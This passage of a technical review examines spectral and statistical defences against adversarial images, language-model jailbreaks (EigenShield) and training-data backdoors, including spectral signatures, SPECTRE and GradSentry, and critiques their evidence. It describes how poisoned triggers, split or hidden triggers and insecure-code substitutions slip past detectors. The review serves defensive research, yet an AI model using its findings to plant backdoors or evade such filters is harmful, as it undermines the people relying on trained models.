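| Tiny ImageNet | 10,000th to last | 1.000 | 0.924 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500th to last | 1.000 | 0.928 |
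| MNIST | 700th to last | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector gave every FGSM image on MNIST a score more than 10 billion standard deviations above the clean average, which suggests a quirk of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) traced the scores to the border pixels, which are almost always zero in clean digits. The last 74 of the 784 components lie mostly on those pixels and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. The detector used the last 85 components, so it computed most of its coefficients by dividing by numbers close to zero, and any change to an image's border sets it off.

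Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried to evade their own detector by requiring the variance of the attacked image to stay within one standard deviation of the clean average. The attack failed for every MNIST digit and 92% of CIFAR-10 images, but the 2017 evaluation later evaded the detector and judged it ineffective on CIFAR.

Other researchers used the same components to remove perturbations or to provoke a response from the network. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) does the opposite of whitening. If two directions have variances of 4 and 0.01, whitening multiplies their coefficients by 0.5 and 10, while one version of this "anti-whitening" multiplies them by 4 and 0.01. In a small MNIST classifier that used the rescaled images, the success rate of gradient attacks fell from 41.42% to 17.06%, while clean accuracy fell from 97.47% to 97.32%. The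 rescaling loses no information, so a network could learn to undo it. The defence presumably works because training puts little pressure on the network to develop the huge weights needed to do so.

*Efficient detection of adversarial images* (2020) randomly changes an image's coefficients along the last components. Clean images should keep their class, because those components contribute little to the picture. Many attacked images lie just past a decision boundary, and a small random change may push them back over it.

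Later detectors used activations instead of pixels. *Btech thesis report on adversarial attack detection and purification* (2022) describes one that trains a classifier for each layer on the principal component coefficients of that layer's activations, together with their maximum, minimum and quartiles.

### Fine texture in the image

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the low-variance components of natural images are mostly fine, high-frequency textures. A detector can look for high frequencies directly, without estimating a covariance matrix.

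*Automated Detection System for Adversarial Examples with High-Frequency Noises Sieve* (2019) smooths out a picture's fine texture with a low-pass filter and treats a change in the classifier's answer as a sign of an attack. In one example, a classifier recognised a picture of an oscilloscope with 99.4% confidence, but answered "ostrich" after the picture was attacked. Applying a 3 × 3 filter to the attacked picture changed the answer back to "oscilloscope", with nearly the original confidence.

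*A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (Corbino, 2026) presents a detector that needs neither training data nor access to the network. It measures how sharply brightness changes from pixel to pixel, using accurate numerical formulas for the gradient of an image. Corbino tested it on a standard photograph of peppers. FGSM, with changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, caused a small classifier to label the peppers a doormat and raised the detector's score to between 4.1 and 5.0 times its clean value. Projected gradient descent (PGD), an iterative attack with the same limit, changed the label to maraca but raised the score to only 1.9 to 2.2 times its clean value.

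These ratios compare the attacked photograph with the clean version of the same photograph, which a defender doesn't have. The detector would need one threshold for all images. A clean picture of gravel could easily score higher than an attacked picture of the sky, so one photograph isn't enough to estimate the false alarm rate.

Corbino also added a smooth perturbation of the same amplitude, and the score stayed within 1% of its clean value. The detector therefore depends on attackers using noise that varies from pixel to pixel. FGSM and PGD produce such noise, but other attacks need not. According to *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, newer attacks that use generative models produce uneven noise patterns and already evade detectors that did well against gradient attacks.

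### Changes that grow from layer to layer

An adversarial perturbation has to change the network's answer, however smooth it is, so a small change at the input becomes a large one at the output. Several recent detectors look for this growth.

*Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data* (Mumcu and Yilmaz, 2025) starts from the conjecture that an attack changes the last layer's activation more than the first layer's. As stated, the conjecture depends on the scale of each layer's activations, which is arbitrary. For example, multiplying a ReLU layer's weights and biases by 1,000 and dividing the next layer's weights by 1,000 makes the change in the first of those layers 1,000 times larger without affecting the network's output. Mumcu and Yilmaz avoided this problem when they tested the conjecture on the image classifier ResNet-50, because they divided each change by the size of the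 activations. The PGD attacks in that test behaved as predicted.

The Layer Regression detector uses a small network, trained only on clean images, to predict the activation just before the final layer from parts of a few earlier activations. For ResNet-50, these parts come from the 5th, 8th and 13th convolutional layers. An attack should barely change the small network's inputs but shift the activation it predicts, so the prediction error serves as the detection score. The choice of layers is a compromise, because accurate prediction is difficult from the very early layers, which the attack barely changes, and gets easier in later layers, which the attack has already changed substantially.

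Mumcu and Yilmaz report that Layer Regression clearly beat other fast detectors on images and also worked for video and speech. Their image tests used only clean images that the network classified correctly and attacked images that it misclassified. This excludes misclassified clean images, which seem the most likely to cause false alarms.

In *Detecting Adversarial Data via Provable Adversarial Noise Amplification*, Mumcu and Yilmaz (2026) proved sufficient conditions for the growth that had been conjectured. They also trained the network to amplify attacks more strongly, using a special architecture and a spectrum-based penalty, so that a lightweight detector can recognise them while the network is in use. They report that the detector worked against standard attacks and one designed to evade it.

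Training a network to amplify perturbations conflicts with certification, which limits how much each layer can amplify them. Amplification makes attacks easier to detect, but an undetected attack may do more damage.

Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Large Shifts*, assume that the growth happens suddenly, at a small number of layers. Their first test, Recovery Testing, works backwards and reconstructs the earlier activations from the last one. If it covers m layers, the score is

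(log m − H) · log(average error)

where H is the entropy of the errors after a softmax, so the first factor is large when one layer has most of the error. With four layers and errors of 9, 1, 1 and 1, the score is 1.51. With four errors of 3, the average is the same but the score is 0. An attack that disturbed all layers equally would score 0 however large the errors were.

A second test applies up to six learned transformations to the image and checks whether the class probabilities shift a lot compared with the activations. The combined detector measures how unusual each test's score would be for a clean image and adds the squares. Unusually low scores count as suspicious as well as high ones, which may catch some attacks that spread evenly over the layers. Yun and colleagues report state-of-the-art detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with little extra computation.

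### How EigenShield filters an embedding

These detectors only reject suspicious inputs. In *EigenShield*, Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2026) instead try to remove the attack and let the model continue. They target jailbreaks, inputs that get a language model to produce content it should refuse. Some of their models also accept images, in which an attacker can hide a perturbation.

EigenShield works on embeddings, the vectors that represent the text or image inside the model. It estimates the covariance matrix of clean embeddings and discards every eigenvector whose eigenvalue lies in the Marchenko–Pastur bulk. The remaining eigenvectors must also pass a stability test. Darabi, Naik and colleagues (2025) describe this test in detail in a longer first version of *EigenShield*.

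For each eigenvector, a small network learns to reconstruct features of the data from a single number, the projection onto that eigenvector. The procedure runs ten times, each time holding out a different tenth of the data, and measures how far the reconstructed features are from the real ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. The score is

exp(median divergence − 10th percentile of the divergences)

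and EigenShield accepts the 75% of eigenvectors with the lowest scores. The smallest eigenvalue among them becomes a cutoff. When an input arrives, EigenShield computes its eigenvalues, keeps the directions whose eigenvalues exceed the cutoff, and projects the embedding onto them.

The score measures only whether the reconstructions are consistent. An eigenvector with a divergence of 5 in all ten runs reconstructs the data badly, yet it gets the best possible score, 1. One with a median divergence of 0.3 and a 10th percentile of 0.1 is far more informative but scores 1.22.

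The cutoff then lets through some directions that the stability test rejected. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 8, 5 and 3, and the eigenvector with eigenvalue 8 fails the test. The cutoff is 3, so a direction with an eigenvalue of 8 still passes when the model is in use. In the published procedure, the stability test therefore only determines how far down the list of eigenvalues the cutoff falls.

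It is also unclear whether rejecting unstable directions helps. Darabi and colleagues varied the share of eigenvectors retained, from 50% to 90%, and attack success fell as the share rose. If the rejected directions carried the attacks, retaining more of them should have increased attack success.

### Attack success and the measure of harm

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, with the best competing defence for each model.

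| Model | No defence | EigenShield | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 82.34 | 5.81 | 25.53 (Erase-and-Check) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.62 | 4.18 | 16.52 (Erase-and-Check) |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 81.61 | 19.20 | 24.73 (CIDER) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 37.20 | 20.37 | 22.74 (CIDER) |

For LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which accept images, an attack succeeds if Perspective API marks the answer as harmful. Perspective API is an automatic service that scores text for toxicity, threats, profanity and similar traits. The paper gives no separate rule for the two text-only models. The LLaVA figures come from 1,225 prompts, each paired with an adversarial image. The prompts are from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that tend to draw toxic continuations.

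A toxicity score is a poor measure of whether a jailbreak worked. Polite, accurate instructions for making a weapon could get a low toxicity score, and so could gibberish. A filter could therefore appear to work very well by damaging the embeddings until the model's output no longer makes sense. GPT-2 is also an odd test case, because OpenAI released it in 2019 without training it to refuse anything.

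Darabi and colleagues write that EigenShield does not degrade harmless content, but the only figures they give for clean inputs are reductions in toxicity of 0 to 2 points. Ruling out damage would require testing whether the filtered model still answers ordinary questions correctly.

Even those figures are doubtful. The eight reductions for models that accept images exactly match the differences between two columns in the 2025 version. Darabi and colleagues label those columns as attack success rates for clean photographs paired with *adversarial* text. LLaVA's rate on RealToxicityPrompts, for example, fell from 1.1% to 0.3%. In a separate experiment in the 2026 paper, also with adversarial text and clean images, EigenShield lowers attack success by 63.1 percentage points on the same model and prompt collection. A rate of 1.1% can't fall by that much, so at least one of the descriptions must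 be wrong or incomplete.

The 2026 paper also tests EigenShield against three attacks that it calls adaptive: GCG, which uses the model's gradients to choose a string of tokens, TAP, which repeatedly rewrites a prompt, and AutoBreach, which searches for effective wordplay. On Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 85.67% to 16.92% for GCG, from 88.12% to 19.65% for TAP and from 89.53% to 21.06% for AutoBreach. All three attacks adapt to the model, but an attack adapted to EigenShield would also have to account for the filter, for instance by computing gradients through the projection. The paper describes no such step, so its results cover attackers who don't know the filter is there. The 2025 version doesn't include these three attacks, and it doesn't test any attack aimed at the filter.

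The result for TAP is also surprising because its prompts are ordinary sentences. Their embeddings should lie mostly along the same directions as those of other ordinary text, so the filter should keep them. Yet attack success fell by more than 68 points, which makes it more important to know what the filter does to harmless prompts.

### Three theorems and a misplaced threshold

Darabi and colleagues support the filter with theorems about a population covariance matrix that contains noise of variance σ², "causal" spikes that carry meaning, and adversarial spikes that come from the attack.

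Theorem 1 assumes that every causal spike is above the detection threshold and every adversarial spike is below it. It concludes that the leading sample eigenvectors converge to the causal directions as p and n grow in a fixed ratio c. This contradicts Paul's formula, which gives an alignment below 1 for any finite spike strength θ, so the estimated directions become exact only if n grows faster than p.

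Theorem 2 keeps the conditions of Theorem 1, including that the adversarial spikes are below the threshold, and adds that they are above it. These conditions contradict each other, so the theorem never applies. Even without the first condition, it would be uninformative. It states that the estimated causal and adversarial subspaces are orthogonal, but the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix are orthogonal whatever the data.

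Under Theorem 3, the projection removes the perturbation and preserves the clean embedding if the perturbation is orthogonal to the causal directions. A user would mostly want to know whether this condition holds, but the theorem assumes it.

Theorem 1 also sets the threshold too high. With σ² = 1 and c = 0.25, as in the earlier examples, a spike becomes visible at θ = 0.5, which is a true variance of 1.5. The paper's background section gives the correct threshold, but the theorem requires θ itself to exceed the bulk edge, (1 + √c)² = 2.25. It therefore treats an adversarial spike with θ = 2 as hidden, although that spike produces a sample eigenvalue of 3.38, far outside the bulk, with an alignment of 0.83. A filter that keeps directions above the bulk would preserve it.

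The same confusion affects a simulation of how accurately the filter finds a direction. Darabi and colleagues divide the true variance along the spike by the bulk edge and report that the alignment is poor up to a ratio of 1, then above 0.95 at a ratio of 1.2. For c = 0.25, a ratio of 1.2 means a true variance of 1.2 × 2.25 = 2.7, so θ = 1.7, and Paul's formula gives

(1 − 0.25/1.7²) / (1 + 0.25/1.7) = 0.913/1.147 = 0.80.

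At a ratio of 1, the alignment is already 0.70. The real transition is at 1.5/2.25, or 0.67, and an alignment of 0.95 requires a ratio of about 3. The paper doesn't give the value of c for this simulation, but an alignment of 0.95 at a ratio of 1.2 would require c to be about 0.005, which means nearly 200 samples per dimension. For embeddings with 4,096 coordinates, that is roughly 770,000 samples.

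An alignment of 0.80 may not weaken the filter much against a perturbation perpendicular to the true direction. The error in the estimated direction is spread over all the other dimensions, so very little of it is likely to point along any particular perturbation. The error distorts the clean embedding more: if the embedding lies entirely along the true direction, projecting it onto the estimated one turns it by 27 degrees and shortens it by 11%.

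### Perturbations inside the preserved subspace

How much of a perturbation survives the filter depends on its angle to the directions the filter keeps. Darabi and colleagues simulated this with synthetic data, varying the smallest angle between the subspace the filter keeps and the subspace of the perturbations. Without the filter, 80% of attacks succeeded. The last column follows from the geometry, for a perturbation at exactly the smallest angle.

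| Smallest angle | Attack success after filtering | Share of squared length that survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 5% | 0% |
| 60° | 20% | 25% |
| 30° | 45% | 75% |

The paper doesn't report this angle for any real attack. LLaVA's drop from 81.61% to 19.20% resembles the 60° case, but a simulation with made-up data is a weak basis for inferring the angle.

For a perturbation in a random direction, the angle would be close to 90°. A filter that keeps 100 of 4,096 directions would preserve about 2.4% of the perturbation's squared length on average. But an attacker who follows the model's gradient doesn't choose directions at random. The model has to respond to the preserved directions to work, so some changes along them will alter its answer. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge that no projection can remove a perturbation that looks the same as the meaning the model needs to keep.

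## Can covariance spectra find poisoned training examples?

A single attacked input gives a detector little evidence, but planting a backdoor through the training data usually takes dozens or hundreds of poisoned examples, which together must teach the network to respond to a trigger. If these examples shift the network's activations in a common direction, the shift should appear in the covariance of the activations across the training set.

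In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) turned this idea into an algorithm that recent papers still build on. They assume that the attacker knows the training data, the network's architecture and the training method, and can add training examples. The developer still trains the network. An attacker might take photographs of aeroplanes, change one pixel in each, and label them as birds. Nothing else in these pictures suggests a bird, so the network learns to rely on the changed pixel.

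### The spectral signatures algorithm

The defender proceeds as follows:

1. Train the network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each class, record the activation h_i that every training example produces at a late layer.
3. Subtract the class's mean activation h̄ from each one, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
4. Compute the top right singular vector v of this matrix, which is the direction in which the class varies most.
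5. Give each example the score ((h_i − h̄)·v)².
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples in every class. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples the defender expects.
7. Train a new network on the remaining data, starting from fresh random weights.

The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or which class the attacker chose.

### Why a shared shift appears in the spectrum

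Suppose that a fraction ε of a class is poisoned, and that the poisoned activations have a mean that differs from the clean mean by a vector Δ. The overall mean then lies εΔ away from the clean mean and (1 − ε)Δ away from the poisoned one. These distances add (1 − ε)·ε²·ΔΔᵀ and ε·(1 − ε)²·ΔΔᵀ to the covariance matrix, which sum to

ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

This term is a spike of strength ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² along the direction of Δ.

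Tran and colleagues proved a sufficient condition for the scores to separate the two groups. If neither group has a variance above σ² in any direction, and

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cutoff exists that fewer than a fraction ε of the clean examples exceed and that fewer than a fraction ε of the poisoned examples fall below.

The proof has two parts. When the spike is large compared with σ², the top eigenvector has to point roughly along Δ, because no other direction has enough variance. Chebyshev's inequality then limits the overlap. Whatever the shape of a distribution, at most a fraction ε of it lies more than σ/√ε from its mean, so two groups whose means are about 2σ/√ε apart along v hardly overlap. (The printed proof drops a factor of 1 − 2ε. With the factor restored, the same argument needs a constant of 5.99 when ε is 0.05, so 6 is just enough, but it needs 7.4 when ε is 0.1.)

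This condition is much stricter than the detection threshold. For a class of 5,000 examples with 64 features each, where 5% of the examples are poisoned and the noise has the same standard deviation σ in every direction, the lemma requires a shift of √(6/0.05)σ ≈ 11σ. The aspect ratio is 64/5,000 = 0.0128, so the detection threshold is a spike of strength √0.0128 ≈ 0.113. A shift of about 1.54σ produces a spike that strong, since 0.05 × 0.95 × 1.54² ≈ 0.113.

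Part of the gap arises because the lemma covers noise of any shape. Most of it arises because the top eigenvalue pools information from all 5,000 examples, and classifying examples one at a time is harder. The table shows the results for Gaussian noise with σ = 1 when the defender removes the 375 highest-scoring examples from a class with 250 poisoned examples.

| Shift | Largest sample eigenvalue | Alignment | Poisoned examples removed, of 250 |
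|---|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 1.24 (the bulk edge) | 0 | 19, as by chance |
| 2σ | 1.27 | 0.60 | 86 |
| 3σ | 1.47 | 0.90 | 184 |
| 4σ | 1.79 | 0.96 | 234 |
| 6σ | 2.73 | 0.99 | 250 |

At a shift of 2σ, the eigenvalue is visibly outside the bulk, but two thirds of the poisoned examples remain after filtering. A better estimate of the direction would help only a little. Even if the defender knew Δ exactly, removing 375 examples would catch about 121 of the 250 poisoned ones, because the bell curves for clean and poisoned examples overlap heavily when their centres are two standard deviations apart.

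Tran and colleagues also give a finite-sample version of the lemma. It raises the constant from 6 to 10 and requires on the order of d·log(n)/ε examples, where d is the number of features and n the number of examples. For the class above, d·log(n)/ε is about 10,900, so 5,000 examples are enough only if the unspecified constant multiplying it is below 0.46.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Tran and colleagues tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, with a ResNet, a standard image classifier. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes, in various colours and positions. The table shows some of the results. Success is the percentage of triggered test images that the network assigned to the attacker's class.

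| Attack | Poisoned images | Success before | Poisoned images left | Success after retraining | Success on a clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes labelled as birds | 250 | 74.2 | 57 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Aeroplanes labelled as birds | 500 | 89.8 | 7 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Cars labelled as cats | 250 | 83.3 | 24 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ships labelled as frogs | 250 | 88.8 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Horses labelled as deer | 250 | 99.3 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
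| Cats labelled as horses | 250 | 99.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The last column isn't zero because even a network with no backdoor mistakes some aeroplanes for birds. In the ResNet experiments, the attack's success rate after retraining was never more than 1.5 percentage points above this baseline. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%, although the algorithm also discards many clean training images. Results for another architecture, VGG, were similar.

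In the weakest case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but they were too few to plant the backdoor again. Among the selected cases, the algorithm missed the most images where the attack had been least successful. This makes sense, because a network that has only partly learned the trigger will shift the poisoned activations less.

The paper's measurements also suggest that the lemma's condition is stricter than the algorithm needs. Adding the poisoned aeroplanes moved the mean activation of the bird class by 6.2 units. With 500 poisoned images among 5,500, that implies a distance of 68 between the clean and poisoned means, or 4.0 times the largest standard deviation of the clean activations. For the cars labelled as cats, the ratio is 5.6. The lemma requires a ratio of 8.1 at this poisoned fraction, but the algorithm missed only 7 of the 500 aeroplanes and none of the cars.

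Tran and colleagues also applied the same procedure directly to the pixels, but it failed. The signal was too weak even when they switched off the random flips and shifts that normally move the trigger around during training. A rough calculation shows why a one-pixel trigger is so hard to find there. If the overall brightness of an image varies with a standard deviation of 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1, then over 3,072 colour values the variance along the brightness direction is 3,072 × 0.15² = 69. Changing one pixel from black to white in 5% of the images gives a variance of only 0.05 × 0.95 × 3 = 0.14. The trained network greatly increases the trigger's share of the variation because the trigger predicts the label so well.

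### When natural variation hides the signal

The top singular vector points along the poisoned shift only if the activations vary more in that direction than in any other. Suppose that clean activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 0.25 along another, and that 5% of the examples are shifted by 3 along the second axis. This shift of six standard deviations should be easy to spot along the second axis, but it raises the variance there only to 0.68. The top singular vector therefore still points along the first axis, and the scores contain no information about the poisoning.

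Tran and colleagues tried to provoke this failure by merging cats and dogs into a single class of "pets", which increased the natural variation. The algorithm still removed every poisoned car from the merged class. When they instead labelled poisoned pets as cars, at most 6 of them remained.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) compares the defence of the same name with the top-singular-vector method on CIFAR-10, poisoned with trucks labelled as deer. Some of the attacks split the trigger into three pixels. Each poisoned training image contains one of the pixels, so the shift spreads over several directions, and the attacker uses all three together at test time. Another attack adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image.

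| Trigger | Poisoned images | Success, no defence | Removed by top singular vector | Success after | Removed by SPECTRE | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2 | 471 | 0.4 | 500 | 0.0 |
| One pixel | 250 | 89.0 | 103 | 88.0 | 249 | 0.1 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7 | 0 | 83.4 | 122 | 0.0 |
| Three pixels, split | 500 | 99.0 | 147 | 97.0 | 486 | 0.0 |
| Wave | 500 | 97.5 | 19 | 97.6 | 493 | 0.4 |
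| Wave | 125 | 91.2 | 0 | 91.6 | 123 | 0.0 |

With 125 single-pixel images, the older method removed only clean images, and the attack became more successful. Each result comes from a single training run, so part of the increase could be due to chance. But removing clean examples raises the poisoned share of the remaining data.

The 2018 algorithm performed much worse in these tests than in its original ones. The choice of classes seems to matter a lot. In nine further pairs of classes, each with 500 poisoned images with a single-pixel trigger, the algorithm removed between 195 and 491 of those images.

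### Robust whitening and the quantum entropy score

If the defender knew the covariance of the clean activations, whitening would solve the problem in the two-axis example. Dividing each coordinate by its clean standard deviation gives both axes a variance of 1 and increases the shift from 3 to 6. The spike then has strength 0.05 × 0.95 × 36 = 1.7 and dominates the spectrum.

The defender, however, has only the mix of clean and poisoned data. Whitening it with the ordinary sample covariance rescales the variance to 1 in every direction, including the poisoned one, so no direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) shows that, in the setting it analyses, filtering doesn't reduce the poisoned fraction if the data is not whitened or is whitened with a non-robust covariance estimate.

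SPECTRE therefore estimates the covariance of the clean examples with a method from robust statistics. The method searches for a quadratic function of the activations that varies much more over the data than it would under a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, removes the examples where the function's values are most extreme, and repeats until it finds no such function.

For Gaussian data, this estimate is provably accurate if the number of examples exceeds about d²/ε², where d is the number of coordinates. The activations in these experiments have 4,096 coordinates, so d² alone is about 17 million, while each class has 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE first reduces d to k, which is at most about 100, by projecting the activations onto their top k singular vectors. Even with k = 50 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee requires about a million examples, so the evidence that the method works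 in practice comes from its experiments.

After whitening, SPECTRE has to combine the directions into one score. Using only the top direction can fail when the poisoned examples vary in many directions. In one experiment with 500 single-pixel images, the top direction was 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. The squared length of the whole whitened activation works in that case but fails when there are few poisoned examples, because dozens of uninformative directions outweigh the useful one.

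The quantum entropy (QUE) score is a compromise. It is a weighted sum of the squared coordinates along the eigenvectors of the whitened data, where a direction with eigenvalue λ has a weight proportional to

exp(α(λ − 1)/(λ_max − 1)).

Hayase and colleagues set α to 4, so eigenvalues of 3, 2 and 1 give weights in the ratio 55 : 7.4 : 1. With α = 0 the score would reduce to the squared length, and with a very large α it would use only the top direction.

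The robust estimate accounts for much of the improvement. With 125 wave-pattern images, SPECTRE found none without whitening, 67 with whitening by the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust one. (The ordinary covariance is better than nothing here because the length of a whitened activation can still be informative.)

The choice of k also matters. A weak attack may appear only in the 85th direction or later, but a large k can include directions in which clean activations have heavy tails, which distort the estimate. With k fixed at 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poisoned examples on average and none in its worst case. Choosing the k with the highest average QUE score raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

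SPECTRE also failed when Hayase and colleagues labelled dogs as cats and split the trigger over three pixels. It removed only 1 of 125 poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 67% of the time after retraining. They suspect the network had already merged the clean and poisoned activations at an earlier layer. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), which tests attacks on small synthetic training sets, also found SPECTRE unreliable across data sets.

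Attackers can also make poisoned examples less distinctive by labelling them correctly and hiding the trigger. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash, 2020) used such examples, and the 2018 algorithm found none of the 100 poisoned images in eight of ten pairs of classes.

### Poisoned code

Models that write or describe code learn from public repositories, where almost anyone can plant examples. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) studied models that summarise a function in one sentence. The poisoned examples taught the models to describe any function containing the trigger as one that loads safely from the disk. Without a defence, every attack had a 100% success rate, even when only 1% of the training data was poisoned.

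The triggers were a fixed piece of code that does nothing, a random piece built from a template ("grammatical"), and changes that depend on the surrounding code ("adaptive"). Earlier work on code used the top 10 singular vectors instead of one. Le and colleagues tried 28 configurations, varying the number of vectors from 1 to 50, the model that supplies the activations (CodeBERT or CodeT5), and the share of the data removed. They tested each configuration on nine combinations of trigger and poisoned fraction, for a total of 252 settings. The table gives attack success after retraining, in per cent.

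| Trigger | Poisoned fraction | Usual configuration | Best of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 5% | 98.3 | 28.1 |
| Fixed | 10% | 100 | 42.1 |
| Grammatical | 5% | 100 | 4.3 |
| Grammatical | 10% | 100 | 99.0 |
| Adaptive | 10% | 39.0 | 13.7 |

In the other four combinations, both configurations reduced attack success to zero. Le and colleagues call the usual configuration suboptimal in six of nine cases, but in one of the six the attack success is 0% with either configuration. They identified the best configuration by retraining the model and attacking it, which requires the trigger, and a defender who had the trigger could search the data for it instead.

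The right number of singular vectors depends on the poisoned fraction. At 1%, average attack success was 98% with one to three vectors and 11% with ten or more. This fits the theory, because a small group of poisoned examples produces a weak spike that ranks below many natural directions. SPECTRE needed a large k against weak attacks for the same reason. Le and colleagues recommend few vectors at higher fractions, but the evidence is weak. At 5%, average success was 76% with few vectors and 82% with many, each with a margin of error of more than 10 points.

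They also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, a more recent code model, with 1% poisoning. Raising the number of vectors from 10 to 50 lowered attack success from 100% to 50% for grammatical triggers and from 25% to 12.5% for adaptive ones, but left it at 100% for fixed triggers. All these rates are multiples of 12.5%, so they may be based on as few as eight test cases.

Researchers usually judge such a defence by recall, the share of poisoned examples the defence removes. But removing 90% of the poisoned examples from a dataset that was 10% poisoned still leaves about 1% of the data poisoned, which was enough for a perfect attack. Le and colleagues recommend measuring the clean share of the remaining data instead. Across all settings, this share's rank correlation with the success of the defence was 0.76, compared with 0.31 for recall.

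Some of the detailed figures are puzzling, though. When the poisoned fraction and the number of examples removed are fixed, recall determines the clean share, so the two measures must rank the configurations in the same order. At 5% poisoning, where the share removed varied only between 10% and 15%, the paper nevertheless reports correlations of −0.05 for recall and 0.57 for the clean share. This large gap suggests that the two weren't calculated on the same basis. A real defender can't calculate either one, since both require knowing which examples are poisoned.

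An attacker may not need a trigger. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) replaced secure programs in the training data with insecure versions that do the same job and left the task descriptions unchanged. The poisoned examples have no common feature that the network could amplify. The table shows how well spectral signatures found these examples using the activations of CodeT5+, the model on which the method worked best. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned.

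| Poisoned fraction | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.42 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

With CodeBERT's activations at 20% poisoning, precision was only 0.03, below the 0.20 that random flagging would achieve. The data set has only about 1,200 training examples, and CodeBERT's activations have 768 coordinates. Even with uniform noise and a common shift, 5% poisoning would therefore have to shift the poisoned examples' activations by about 4σ to cross the detection threshold.

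Semgrep, a program that searches code for known insecure patterns, did better than spectral signatures at every poisoned fraction. When 5% of the examples were poisoned, its precision was 0.30 and its recall was 0.58. At 20%, these rose to 0.80 and 0.62. Semgrep doesn't use the model, and it wouldn't help against a backdoor whose poisoned examples contain harmless code.

### Gradients instead of covariances

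*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) scores each training example without comparing it with the others. The method is for language models that a developer is fine-tuning on untrusted data. For each example, it computes the gradient matrix, which describes how the example would change the weights of the model's output layer. It takes the 16 largest singular values (from part of the matrix, to save time), divides them by their sum, and computes their entropy on a scale from 0, if one singular value dominates, to 1, if all 16 are equal. Zhao and colleagues found that poisoned examples have higher entropy, which they attribute to such examples having to preserve the model's normal behaviour and encode the trigger at the same time.

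The method flags examples above a cutoff, which it places in the valley between the two peaks of the entropy distribution, or at 0.7 if there is no clear valley. In tests on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering data sets and four kinds of trigger, it found every poisoned example and reduced attack success to zero, from between 50% and 99.5%. It also discarded clean examples. In one test with 10% poisoning, about 44% of the flagged examples were clean, and these made up nearly 9% of all the clean data. In the same test, a rival method that clusters gradients missed 11% of the poisoned examples but made fewer false alarms, and it also reduced attack success to zero.

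A simpler possible explanation for the entropy difference is that entropy partly measures the length of the answer. The gradient of the output layer is a sum of rank-one matrices, one per answer token, so a three-token answer gives at most three non-zero singular values. All four attacks lengthen answers that are often only a few words long by adding the same sentence, which invites the user to click a malicious link. If entropy does reflect length, long unpoisoned answers would cause false alarms, and an attack that replaced one short answer with another would be harder to detect.

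### What the defender must know in advance

The covariance methods need an estimate of the poisoned fraction to decide how many examples to remove. If a class contains 500 poisoned examples and the defender expects at most 100, the algorithm removes 150 examples and leaves at least 350 poisoned ones. Overestimating is safer but discards clean data. Preparing for 500 poisoned images in each CIFAR-10 class means removing 750 per class, about 15% of the training set. SPECTRE also uses the fraction in its robust estimate, but the share of poisoned examples it found changed little once it removed more examples than were poisoned.

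Because the defence removes a fixed share of examples, it removes some even when the data is clean. When Improta ran spectral signatures on an unpoisoned data set, the method flagged about 10% of it. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) applies the method to medical images and has the same problem. Raw scores aren't comparable between classes, so it ranks examples within each class and marks the top 10%, whether or not the class is poisoned. It combines this rank with a test for whether the class splits into a large and a small cluster, which reduces false alarms but doesn't eliminate them.

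Comparing the top eigenvalue with the Marchenko–Pastur bulk edge doesn't solve this problem, since clean activations also have high-variance directions. In Tran and colleagues' data, the top singular value of the bird class rose from 1,194 to 1,613 when they added the poisoned aeroplanes. The clean class already had a second singular value of 1,116, and a defender who sees only 1,613 can't tell how much of it is natural. SPECTRE instead compares classes and selects the one with the highest average QUE score. This identified the poisoned class in every attack with a success rate above 33%, but SPECTRE always selects a class, even if none is poisoned.

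The covariance methods also assume that poisoned examples are a minority of their class. If they make up 60% of it, the clean examples lie farther from the class mean, get higher scores and are removed first. GradSentry scores every example separately, so it avoids this problem and doesn't require knowing the poisoned fraction. Zhao and colleagues report that it works when anywhere from 1% to 90% of the data is poisoned.

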